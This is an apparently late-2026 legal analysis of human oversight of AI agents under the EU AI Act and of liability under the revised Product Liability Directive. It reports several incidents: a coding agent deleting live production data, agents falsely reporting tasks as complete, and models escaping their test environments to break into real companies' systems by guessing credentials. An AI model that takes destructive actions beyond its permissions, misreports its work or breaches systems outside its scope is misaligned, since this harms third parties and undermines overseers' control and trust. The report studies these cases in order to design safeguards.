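An agent that rarely makes an error on a single step can still be fairly likely to make one over a whole task. This weakens the argument, which vendors may make, that a reliable agent needs little checking. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With twenty steps at 99% each, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

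| Steps in the task | Chance of an error at 99% per step | Chance of an error at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The agent would need to get about 99.95% of steps right, or make at most one mistake in 2,000 steps, to bring the chance of an error in a twenty-step task below 1%.

Approving every step helps little if people approve by habit. Suppose the user catches 13.6% of the errors, as in Anthropic's study, and the agent then corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.864%, and the chance of at least one error in the twenty steps falls from 18% to 16%.

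These figures measure errors, and most errors do no damage. Agents also detect and correct some of their own mistakes, so the risk of a wrong final result is lower than the formula implies. But one mistake can also make later steps wrong. If an agent treats live data as a test copy, it can carry out every later command correctly and still destroy the data.

### Agents outside the high-risk list

Neither Air Canada's chatbot nor the coding agent at PocketOS would normally be high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to them even after December 2027. The Act does not define "agent". What matters is the use, and Nannini and colleagues sort common kinds of agent accordingly:

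- Agents that screen CVs, assess creditworthiness, suggest diagnoses as a medical device or manage critical infrastructure are high-risk.
- Agents that answer customers, write code, process invoices, draft marketing emails, do research or manage someone's calendar usually are not, unless they feed into a high-risk decision.

An agent that summarises meetings becomes high-risk if the company starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the company may then become its provider.

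Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would make it harder for sellers of general-purpose agents to avoid this problem with a line in the terms of service, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a vendor whose sales page shows the agent sorting CVs should not be able to rely on small print that prohibits using it for hiring.

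Many cases will remain unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study from 2023, before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. They also ask whether an agent that trains staff inside a company counts as vocational training, which is on the high-risk list.

For agents outside the list, the Act requires little more than transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. Among other safety laws, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it protects systems against intrusion and manipulation, and the PocketOS agent caused its damage without an attacker. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires a provider to show in advance that an agent outside the list will not harm people in normal operation.

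A company that omits oversight because its AI system is not high-risk may comply with the AI Act and still be liable to customers. Moffatt's claim did not depend on whether the chatbot was high-risk, and a European customer could likewise rely on contract or negligence law.

### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

Lawyers disagree about whether the oversight rules make sense for agents on the high-risk list. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve over an agent. An overseer has to be able to understand what the agent is doing as it acts, and someone has to be able to halt or reverse its actions. A stop button is useful only if somebody knows when to press it, and in a new situation people may not recognise the danger in time. Halting "in a safe state" also requires that a safe state exists. For example, stopping a recruitment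 agent doesn't withdraw the 200 rejection emails it has already sent.

They add that the provider of an agent often builds it on another company's model. The provider has to help overseers interpret the agent's output, but the Act does not oblige the model's supplier to disclose enough about the model's behaviour for the provider to do so. The provider may therefore be unable to give the deployer the explanation it owes, much as a bank may be unable to explain a score it bought.

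They also argue, less convincingly, that the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers must specify. They say Article 26 requires only competent staff, monitoring and compliance with the instructions. But Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures the provider has indicated, which makes sense only if deployers have to implement them.

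Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already covers agents, because its definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy and adaptation after sale, and because its duties depend on what the system does and whom it affects. They also point out that Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person need not approve every step. Whether someone must approve an action beforehand, watch it happen or check it later depends on the residual risk the provider found in its risk assessment.

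Their optimism does not extend to agents whose behaviour drifts. They distinguish several ways an agent can change after sale. Choosing among documented tools stays within what the provider has assessed, while unplanned learning from users may count as a substantial modification, as it can with other hiring software. The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour shifts without anyone planning it, for instance because it accumulates memories across sessions.

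Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates a manager liked. In January it ranks people with career breaks normally. By June it ranks them lower because the manager happened to reject several. An auditor can tell whether this is random variation or a real change only if the provider kept dated copies of the agent's memory, tools and rules and can rerun the January version. If the provider can't trace the change, it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

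A paper written in April 2026 treated the requirement to make drift in AI agents traceable as already in force. The Omnibus has since given providers of hiring agents another year to comply.

The two papers agree on most of the facts but differ over what follows if an agent cannot be understood or stopped. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the law fits agents badly, while Nannini and colleagues conclude that such an agent does not comply with the law. For high-risk uses, Nannini and colleagues have the better view, since a law requiring brakes is not defective for assuming that cars can stop. But this view helps only if someone keeps non-compliant agents off the market. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act relies mainly on providers to assess their own systems, and a provider that cannot detect drift may sincerely report that there is none.

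### Limits set before the agent acts

If people cannot follow an agent's every step, they can decide in advance what it may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory oversight in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Before the agent starts, the person in charge sets the rules, constraints and values it will work within, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and improves the rules for the next round.

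One example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so it would defeat the purpose if she had to approve each reply, and a monthly summary would come too late to protect a confidential result. Instead, she might tell it to accept or decline routine meetings on its own, never discuss unpublished work, and forward her anything from a journalist.

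Human managers delegate in a similar way, but new employees learn much that nobody writes down, and the manager can ask whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues argue that neither safeguard is reliable with an agent, so the person in charge has to spell out even the obvious. The rule about git commands at PocketOS did not do this.

Baum and colleagues write that failures can occur in specifying the agent's limits, building them into the system, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting it later. Separating these stages helps assign responsibility because different people may control each one. PocketOS may have failed at the first stage by not ruling out deletions, and at the second by relying on written instructions when a restricted token would have worked. The agent may also have failed to comply with the evident purpose of its rules, but a restricted token would have made that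 failure harmless.

They also hold that the person who sets the limits must answer for the outcome regardless of fault, because she could have taken precautions. But Sterz and colleagues would not hold an overseer responsible for a risk she could not have known about. The two positions can be reconciled, because answering for an outcome can mean explaining it and putting it right without accepting blame. Employers should still be careful with this idea. An employer that makes a junior employee write the agent's rules but gives her no control over its tools or access rights has created another liability sponge.

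Limits set in advance can miss harm that builds up from permitted actions. In an experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, with authority to choose stock and set prices. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000. Setting prices was the agent's job, so a list of permitted actions would not have prevented the losses, though a cap on total daily losses might have. Discrimination is harder to cap because a hiring agent can reject each applicant within its authority, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

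### Approval only for high-impact actions

People can consider each request more carefully if they receive fewer of them. Nannini and colleagues would require advance approval only for actions whose consequences are irreversible and too risky to leave to later review. These could include payments, emails to people outside the company and changes to a live database. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 12 are of this kind, one person can review each of the 12 properly.

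The agent should not decide which actions those are. Nannini and colleagues propose separate software between the agent and its tools, which applies rules while the agent is running. When the agent proposes an action, the software looks up the type of business decision involved and how risky that type is. It combines this with current information, such as how uncertain the model is and who would be affected, then either allows the action or holds it for the person with authority over it. For example, a credit decision close to the cut-off would go to a loan officer, while a clear one might be allowed automatically. Steps that don't depend on the held action continue, so the company has less reason to switch the checks off.

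This is still largely a proposal, and Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does all of it. A simpler version is already possible where the company that carries out the action also runs the check. By the PocketOS agent's own account, it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, so an approval rule that relied on the agent's description might never have triggered. But Railway's servers received the actual command to delete a volume and could have required a person to confirm it, regardless of the agent's assumption.

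Selective approval also has gaps. Someone has to list the high-impact actions in advance, and any action they miss will go through without approval. The approver also sees only the last step in a chain. A request to pay a €4,000 invoice may look correct even though the agent matched it to the wrong order ten steps earlier. The approver needs to see the order itself, for the same reason that citations helped the people checking debt claims. Holding an action can also do harm, for example if a supplier stops deliveries because a payment waited for approval over a long weekend.

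### Review afterwards

Checking an agent's finished work takes less time than approving each step and can reveal patterns that no single approval would show. It is the only one of these methods with a good chance of detecting the recruitment agent's drift between January and June.

It comes too late for anything that cannot be undone, so it works best with a delay. Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. If the 48-hour undo period had already applied to programs, PocketOS could probably have recovered its data before the rental firms opened on Saturday. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Software companies can apply it to deletions fairly easily. A company could also hold an email to a rejected applicant in an outbox for an hour, but once she has read it, the company can do little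 more than apologise.

The reviewer also needs records that do not come from the agent, such as the bank's record of a refund. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed they had not. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have accepted those reports.

Reviewers will usually have time to check only a sample, and a random sample often misses rare errors. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them are seriously wrong, and a reviewer checks a random 5%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so in most months the reviewer would check 500 actions and find none of them. She can improve the odds by checking the actions with the largest sums or the most unusual recipients, but then she will rarely look at ordinary rejections and small refunds,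 where a consistent bias against one group could continue for months.

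## Who can claim compensation for harm from AI

The car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS could presumably claim under a contract. Someone without a contract has two main ways to claim compensation for harm from AI in the EU. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Fault-based liability, which comes from national law, requires the victim to show that someone was careless or broke a legal duty. The EU has rewritten its product liability rules with AI in mind, and the new rules apply from 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed making fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

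### Software as a product

The new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or rents it as a service. Its recitals give AI systems as an example of software and treat the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as its manufacturer.

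The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

Information is not a product either. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could make the same argument about wrong medical advice, but the argument should usually fail because the chatbot is itself a product whose function is to produce answers. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

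The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. This matters for AI because a developer can follow good practice at every step and still release a model that fails on some patients.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes, including harm from unplanned drift in an AI agent.

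Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A vendor whose system is safe only if an overseer stays alert for hours should therefore expect a court to treat inattention as part of foreseeable use. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an AI system that reads hospital scans does not become defective when a more accurate one comes out.

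### Which damage counts

Only natural persons can be victims under the directive. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over her claim, but a company cannot claim for its own losses. The type of damage matters too:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself |
| Damage to property | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used only for work |
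| Destruction or corruption of private data | Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly |
| Financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as lost earnings after an injury | Purely financial loss |

Suppose a faulty AI tool ruins a freelancer's laptop and wipes its disk. She can claim for the laptop, because she also used it privately, and for her family photos, but not for her clients' files. If she had a free backup of the photos, their deletion probably caused her no financial loss. The new directive no longer excludes the first €500 of property damage, as the old one did.

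### Whom the victim can sue

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on the product. If a defective component made the product defective, the victim can also sue the component's manufacturer. For example, if a faulty model makes a medical device unsafe, a patient could sue both the device maker and the model's supplier.

If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many AI companies are, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

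Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use. But a hospital or employer that only uses someone else's AI system is not among the parties liable under the directive. Victims therefore cannot use the directive to claim against such a deployer for failing to staff oversight properly, which is the deployer's main duty under Article 26 of the AI Act.

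If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to someone else's mistake, such as an overseer's. A court can reduce the award only for the fault of the victim or of someone she is responsible for. In *Benavides*, Tesla did not have to pay the driver's share of the compensatory damages, but under the directive, a carmaker whose defective car injured a bystander would owe the bystander the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

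No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the victim, but a contract can affect who ultimately bears the loss. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to seek repayment from the firm. The victim loses nothing, but the firm then has less reason to find defects in its software.

### Evidence and presumptions

A victim who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

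The directive regulates disclosure only between the parties to a lawsuit. If a patient sues a software company, national law determines whether she can also get the hospital's records. The parties could also dispute what is "at the defendant's disposal" when a vendor stores data that its contracts assign to customers, as in the Workday case.

The court presumes that the product was defective if:

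- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it owes;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The second presumption could give Article 14 of the AI Act a role in compensation. Once that article applies, a victim could try to prove that the provider designed a system that nobody could effectively oversee. If she succeeded, and the court accepted that Article 14 was meant to prevent her kind of injury, it would presume that the system was defective. The same presumption can apply if a system lacks the logging function that the law requires. It probably does not apply if the system has that function but a hospital deletes the logs after six months.

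If the victim proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link after the defendant discloses evidence, the victim only has to show that it is likely, without explaining how the AI system works, and the court then presumes it.

This lower threshold can decide a case. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a defect in diagnostic software caused a patient's injury. Many national courts would normally require a higher probability, so the patient would lose. The directive does not define "likely", but if it means more than 50%, the patient would win unless the manufacturer disproved the link.

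The manufacturer can rebut every presumption, and in most cases the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, therefore goes too far when it argues that manufacturers of complex products will have to prove in court that their products are safe, without the claimant first proving a defect. But it also reports that Swedish lawmakers interpret the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, although the directive's recitals state that it aims to avoid one.

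### Defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A vendor that updates its model remotely will therefore find it hard to avoid liability for defects that arise after the sale.

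The most controversial defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. An AI developer might argue that it was impossible to predict how a large model would behave with an unusual patient. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. If published research had shown that similar models fail on scans from older machines, the defence would be unlikely to cover that failure.

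Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation generally ends ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include an AI system's continuous learning, starts a new ten-year period.

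### Which countries have complied

People generally can't rely on a directive against a company until it becomes national law. The deadline for that is 9 December 2026, three days after the date as of which this report describes the law. The original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", and the European Parliament's short official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the same date. A correction changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states from about August.

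At least five countries have adopted laws implementing the EU Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia. Germany's parliament was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed its law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new German rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

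| Latest known status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft or bill, not adopted by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in August, no draft | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

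Some countries in the last three rows may have adopted a law since August. Several in the second row will almost certainly be late. Austria's justice ministry published its draft only on 23 October, and Poland's draft was still in consultation. Bulgaria plans to apply its law retroactively if parliament misses the deadline. In other countries that miss it, someone harmed by a product sold after 9 December may have to rely on the old national rules for a while, or try to recover their losses from the state for failing to change them.

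The national laws implementing the EU's new Product Liability Directive are supposed to give victims the same protection, but the drafts differ. Finland and Sweden would help claimants who face "difficulties" in proving their case, even if those difficulties are not "excessive", according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland also rejects the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the directive allows. A patient injured by the same software might therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

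Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so victims will need those rules for years. It is easy to tell which rules apply to a car, because the manufacturer sells it once. It is harder to tell for a cloud service launched in 2025 and updated every month since. An update that substantially modifies the service should bring it under the new directive, but the parties will probably argue over which updates do.

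### Claims based on fault

The directive leaves contract and fault-based claims to national law, which varies a great deal between countries. French law allows compensation for any kind of damage caused by someone's fault, including purely financial loss, which Germany's main rule on negligence generally excludes.

Faegre Drinker says it is unsettled whether victims in Germany can still bring fault-based claims alongside the new product liability rules. They probably can, because the directive preserves claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness, and its recitals mention fault as an example. For instance, a claim that a hospital ignored the vendor's instructions does not depend on a defect.

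Proving the claim is the harder problem. With AI, a victim may have to show that someone breached a duty, that the breach affected the system's output, and that the output harmed her. She may be able to prove the breach with a witness and the harm with a medical report. But to prove that the breach affected the output, she has to know what the system would have done without the breach, and usually only the companies involved can find that out.

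### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to address this. It would have left the conditions for fault to national law but changed the rules of proof. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty.

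The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. The victim would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to protect her and that the AI system's output caused her damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output, if this was reasonably likely. The defendant could have tried to disprove that link.

The relevant breaches included a deployer failing to monitor a high-risk system as instructed or to suspend it when necessary, and a provider designing a system that people could not effectively oversee. The proposal would have linked the AI Act's oversight duties to compensation, which the Act itself does not do.

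Suppose a clinic uses software that sorts brain scans into "urgent" and "routine". The instructions require the clinic to stop using the software after replacing a scanner until the vendor has recalibrated it. The clinic replaces a scanner but keeps using the software, which marks a stroke patient's scan as routine, and no doctor looks at it for two days. Without the proposal, the patient may have to prove that recalibrated software would have marked her scan as urgent. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed this unless the clinic showed that recalibrated software would have made the same mistake.

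But a serious weakness of the proposal was that its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the decision that caused the damage. The reasoning was that tracing the damage to that person would be no harder than in a case without AI. This underestimates how much advice influences people, as the trial with doctors in Pakistan showed. The exclusion also gave companies a reason to add a token human review. They could have argued that a recruiter's click on "confirm" took a case outside the directive, although courts might have rejected that argument.

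### The injured patient

A hospital uses diagnostic software sold in the EU in 2027. The software reports a patient's lung scan as clear, and a radiologist who has 90 seconds to review it agrees. Eight months later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the original image and has since spread.

The Product Liability Directive fits the patient's claim best. She has suffered a physical injury, the software is a product, and she can sue its maker without proving that it was careless. If the maker is in California, she can sue the EU importer instead. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes her.

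Her main difficulty is proving a defect. No software finds every tumour, so one missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. Suppose the software finds 94% of tumours overall but only 78% in patients with scars from an old lung infection, and she has such scars. A court could well decide that these patients were entitled to expect better detection, or at least a design that sent their scans for a closer reading. She needs the maker's test results to discover the gap, and the directive lets her ask for them. If the maker never tested the software on scarred lungs, the results will not show the gap, but the lack of testing may help persuade the court that a defect is likely.

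The maker will probably reply that the software was safe because a doctor always had to check it. This is its best argument, since safety depends on how people use a product. Whether the argument succeeds should depend on what radiologists do in practice. If the maker knew that hospitals allowed 90 seconds per scan, and that radiologists working at that pace usually agreed with the software, it cannot judge the product's safety by what an unhurried expert would have seen.

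Even if she proves a defect, it might not have caused all of her injury, because the cancer could have spread despite earlier treatment. The presumptions may help her show causation, but she will still need medical experts.

Her claim against the hospital must be based on fault or on her treatment contract. She could argue that 90 seconds was too little time for a careful reading. The AI Liability Directive would probably not have helped with this claim, because a radiologist made the final decision. It would have helped the stroke patient, because no doctor had seen that patient's scan.

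### The rejected applicant

The applicant who scored 54 after taking two years off to care for a parent has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because its recitals exclude claims based only on discrimination or purely financial loss, however defective the software was. Medically recognised psychological harm from the rejection would count in principle, but she would have to argue that the hiring tool lacked the *safety* people can expect from it. Few courts are likely to accept that argument for an ordinary rejection.

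Equality law can help a woman rejected by scoring software if the score disadvantaged women. But software can also reject someone for a reason unrelated to any protected group. If it misreads her Portuguese degree as a secondary school certificate, and would do the same to anyone with that document, equality law might offer her nothing, even if the error is obvious once somebody looks.

She could also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if the employer unlawfully rejected her without human involvement or used inaccurate data about her. The article covers damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including non-material damage such as distress. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, the vendor may itself have taken the automated decision if the employer drew strongly on its score. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough, so she must prove damage,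 but there is no minimum level of seriousness.

The outcome of a fault-based claim depends heavily on the country. In a country that compensates purely financial loss, a rejected job applicant might claim for the lost chance of a job. If she had a one in ten chance of getting the job, and it would have brought her €20,000 more than she otherwise earned, the lost chance was worth about €2,000. She could easily spend more than that on a lawyer and a machine-learning expert.

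The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let a rejected job applicant demand evidence from the employer and the vendor. It would not have created compensation for a loss that national law excludes, and its presumption of causation might not have applied if a recruiter had confirmed the rejection. It would therefore have helped an applicant rejected automatically by software in France more than one rejected by a hurried recruiter in Germany.

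### The company that an AI agent broke into

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be within the test's scope. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

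The Commission has responded by relying on the AI Act. A spokesperson said that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The Commission considers that these duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, has been able to enforce them. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and it has sent developers formal requests for information.

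The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. By late October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

None of this compensates a company whose systems an AI agent has entered. If such a company spent €80,000 on security experts and lost two days of business worth €120,000, it would face three obstacles to claiming compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

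The most basic obstacle is that only natural persons can claim, and the harmed party is a company. Even a sole trader could not recover the cost, because the servers and files are professional property and data. The developer could also say that it never placed the model on the market. A test in California is not a first use in the EU, so the developer has probably not put the model into service there either.

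The last defence is weaker if the test used a model already on sale in Europe. The developer might still answer that the tested agent, with its special tools and instructions, was a different product from the one it sold. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, raises another possible defence, that the product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it did not want this. Under the wording of the recitals, it should not be. They excuse a manufacturer if "a person other than themselves" caused the product to leave the manufacturing process, but an agent that guesses a password is not a person, and the developer had set it to work.

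Individuals might have a slightly stronger claim. If an agent deleted private photos from a hosting company's servers, the photos' owners would have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, but their claim would still depend on whether the model was on the market. If the agent only read or copied the photos, the directive would not apply, because it treats data leaks separately from data destruction.

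The company therefore needs a fault-based claim. Its best evidence is likely to be the developer's own public account, which most victims of AI do not have. It would still have to show that the developer ran the test carelessly, for example by leaving an internet connection open or failing to watch the agent. Much of its €200,000 loss is also likely to count as purely financial in Germany, unless the intrusion damaged its property or violated another protected right. A contract with the developer would help, but a company that an agent reached by accident may not have one.

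Companies could have used the 2022 proposal's rules, but the rules would have helped this company only a little. The disclosure rule covered high-risk systems, which usually don't include a research model in a security test. For other AI systems, the presumption of causation applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link. Here the link between the open connection and the intrusion may be fairly easy to prove. The company would have more difficulty showing that the developer was careless and recovering financial losses, and the proposal left both matters to national law.

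### The debate in Parliament

On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated global rules for AI, and members disagreed over whether Europe needs a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, and said everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

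Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. He said that no agreement was in sight and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, argued that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. She accused the Socialists and Greens of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind.

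| Answer | Patient | Applicant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the AI Act alone | Safer design and oversight, but no compensation | The same, and perhaps an explanation | Regulators can act, but no compensation |
| Add the new Product Liability Directive | A good claim if she can show a defect | No claim | No claim |
| Revive the 2022 proposal | Some help against the hospital, if no doctor decided | Evidence, and some help if the rejection was automatic | Little help |
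| Pass a law that covers testing | Little change | Little change | Potentially a strong claim |

Kokalari's case is weakest on compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, pointed out in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Kokalari's case is stronger on prevention and timing. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how many injuries they will prevent, and a new law would bring immediate costs for developers. But people injured despite the Act will need compensation, even if there are few of them.

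Síkela's answer is right about the patient, who will have a much better claim from 9 December. It is wrong about the applicant and the company, because the Product Liability Directive deliberately excludes their kinds of loss. The Council's reluctance explains why the Commission gave up on the proposal, but it is not evidence that victims can do without it. Governments may have had a reasonable objection, since the proposal would have changed how national courts handle fault, and member states already disagree about the wording of the product liability presumptions.

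Agius Saliba is right that withdrawing the proposal left victims worse off. The proposal would have let the rejected applicant demand evidence from a deployer, which the Product Liability Directive does not let her do. But reviving the same text would not give her a right to compensation for financial loss, and a human decision would still be a reason to exclude a case. A better version would apply whenever an AI system's output substantially influenced the decision, whether or not a person confirmed it.

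Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger works well for the patient, but the new directive already treats medical software like a charger. The comparison does not work for the company or the rejected job applicant. Under the directive, a charger's manufacturer would not have to compensate a company for a burnt-out office, and chargers do not make hiring decisions. Treating AI developers exactly like other manufacturers would therefore not improve either claimant's position.

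Her proposal to cover testing goes further and directly addresses the company's problem. Members outside her party share the worry. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named van Sparrentak, Benifei and the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the protection of people and businesses from developers' experiments. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

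To help the company recover its €200,000, such a law would have to let businesses claim compensation and cover the cost of investigating an intrusion. It would also have to specify whether the victim must prove carelessness. Developers can object that liability without fault would discourage the security tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release. That is a real drawback, though a developer can reduce it by isolating its tests properly and buying insurance. The company whose systems the agent enters has no say in how the developer runs the test and usually doesn't know about it.

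## What an organisation can do

Whatever liability law Europe adopts, a company that uses AI can already reduce the harm behind these claims and settle in advance who is responsible for it. For example, a lender buys an AI system to assess loan applications and runs it itself. Each day the system assesses 1,000 applications, approving 800 and refusing 200. These figures are hypothetical, and a real lender could substitute its own. A result counts as wrong if it breaks the lender's own rules on the true facts, for instance because the system misread a payslip.

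### List the system and its legal roles

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider of AI agents should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The lender is a deployer and its system is not an agent, but it needs much the same list because it has to know which systems it uses in order to manage them.

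The record is a one-page inventory entry. It lists the vendor, the model version, the purpose, the data sources (including any score the lender buys from a credit agency) and whether the system can send a refusal by itself. It also lists the legal roles of the vendor, which is the provider, and the lender, which is the deployer and is responsible under the GDPR for how it uses applicants' data. The entry should note what would change those roles. For example, the lender may become the provider if it retrains the model on its own customers' data.

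Suppliers sometimes add AI features to software a company already uses, without anyone at the company choosing them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) reports in its guidance, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that the drug company MSD confines such features to the supplier's own product by default. The lender could do the same until someone has written an inventory entry for the new feature.

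### Name a risk owner who can stop it

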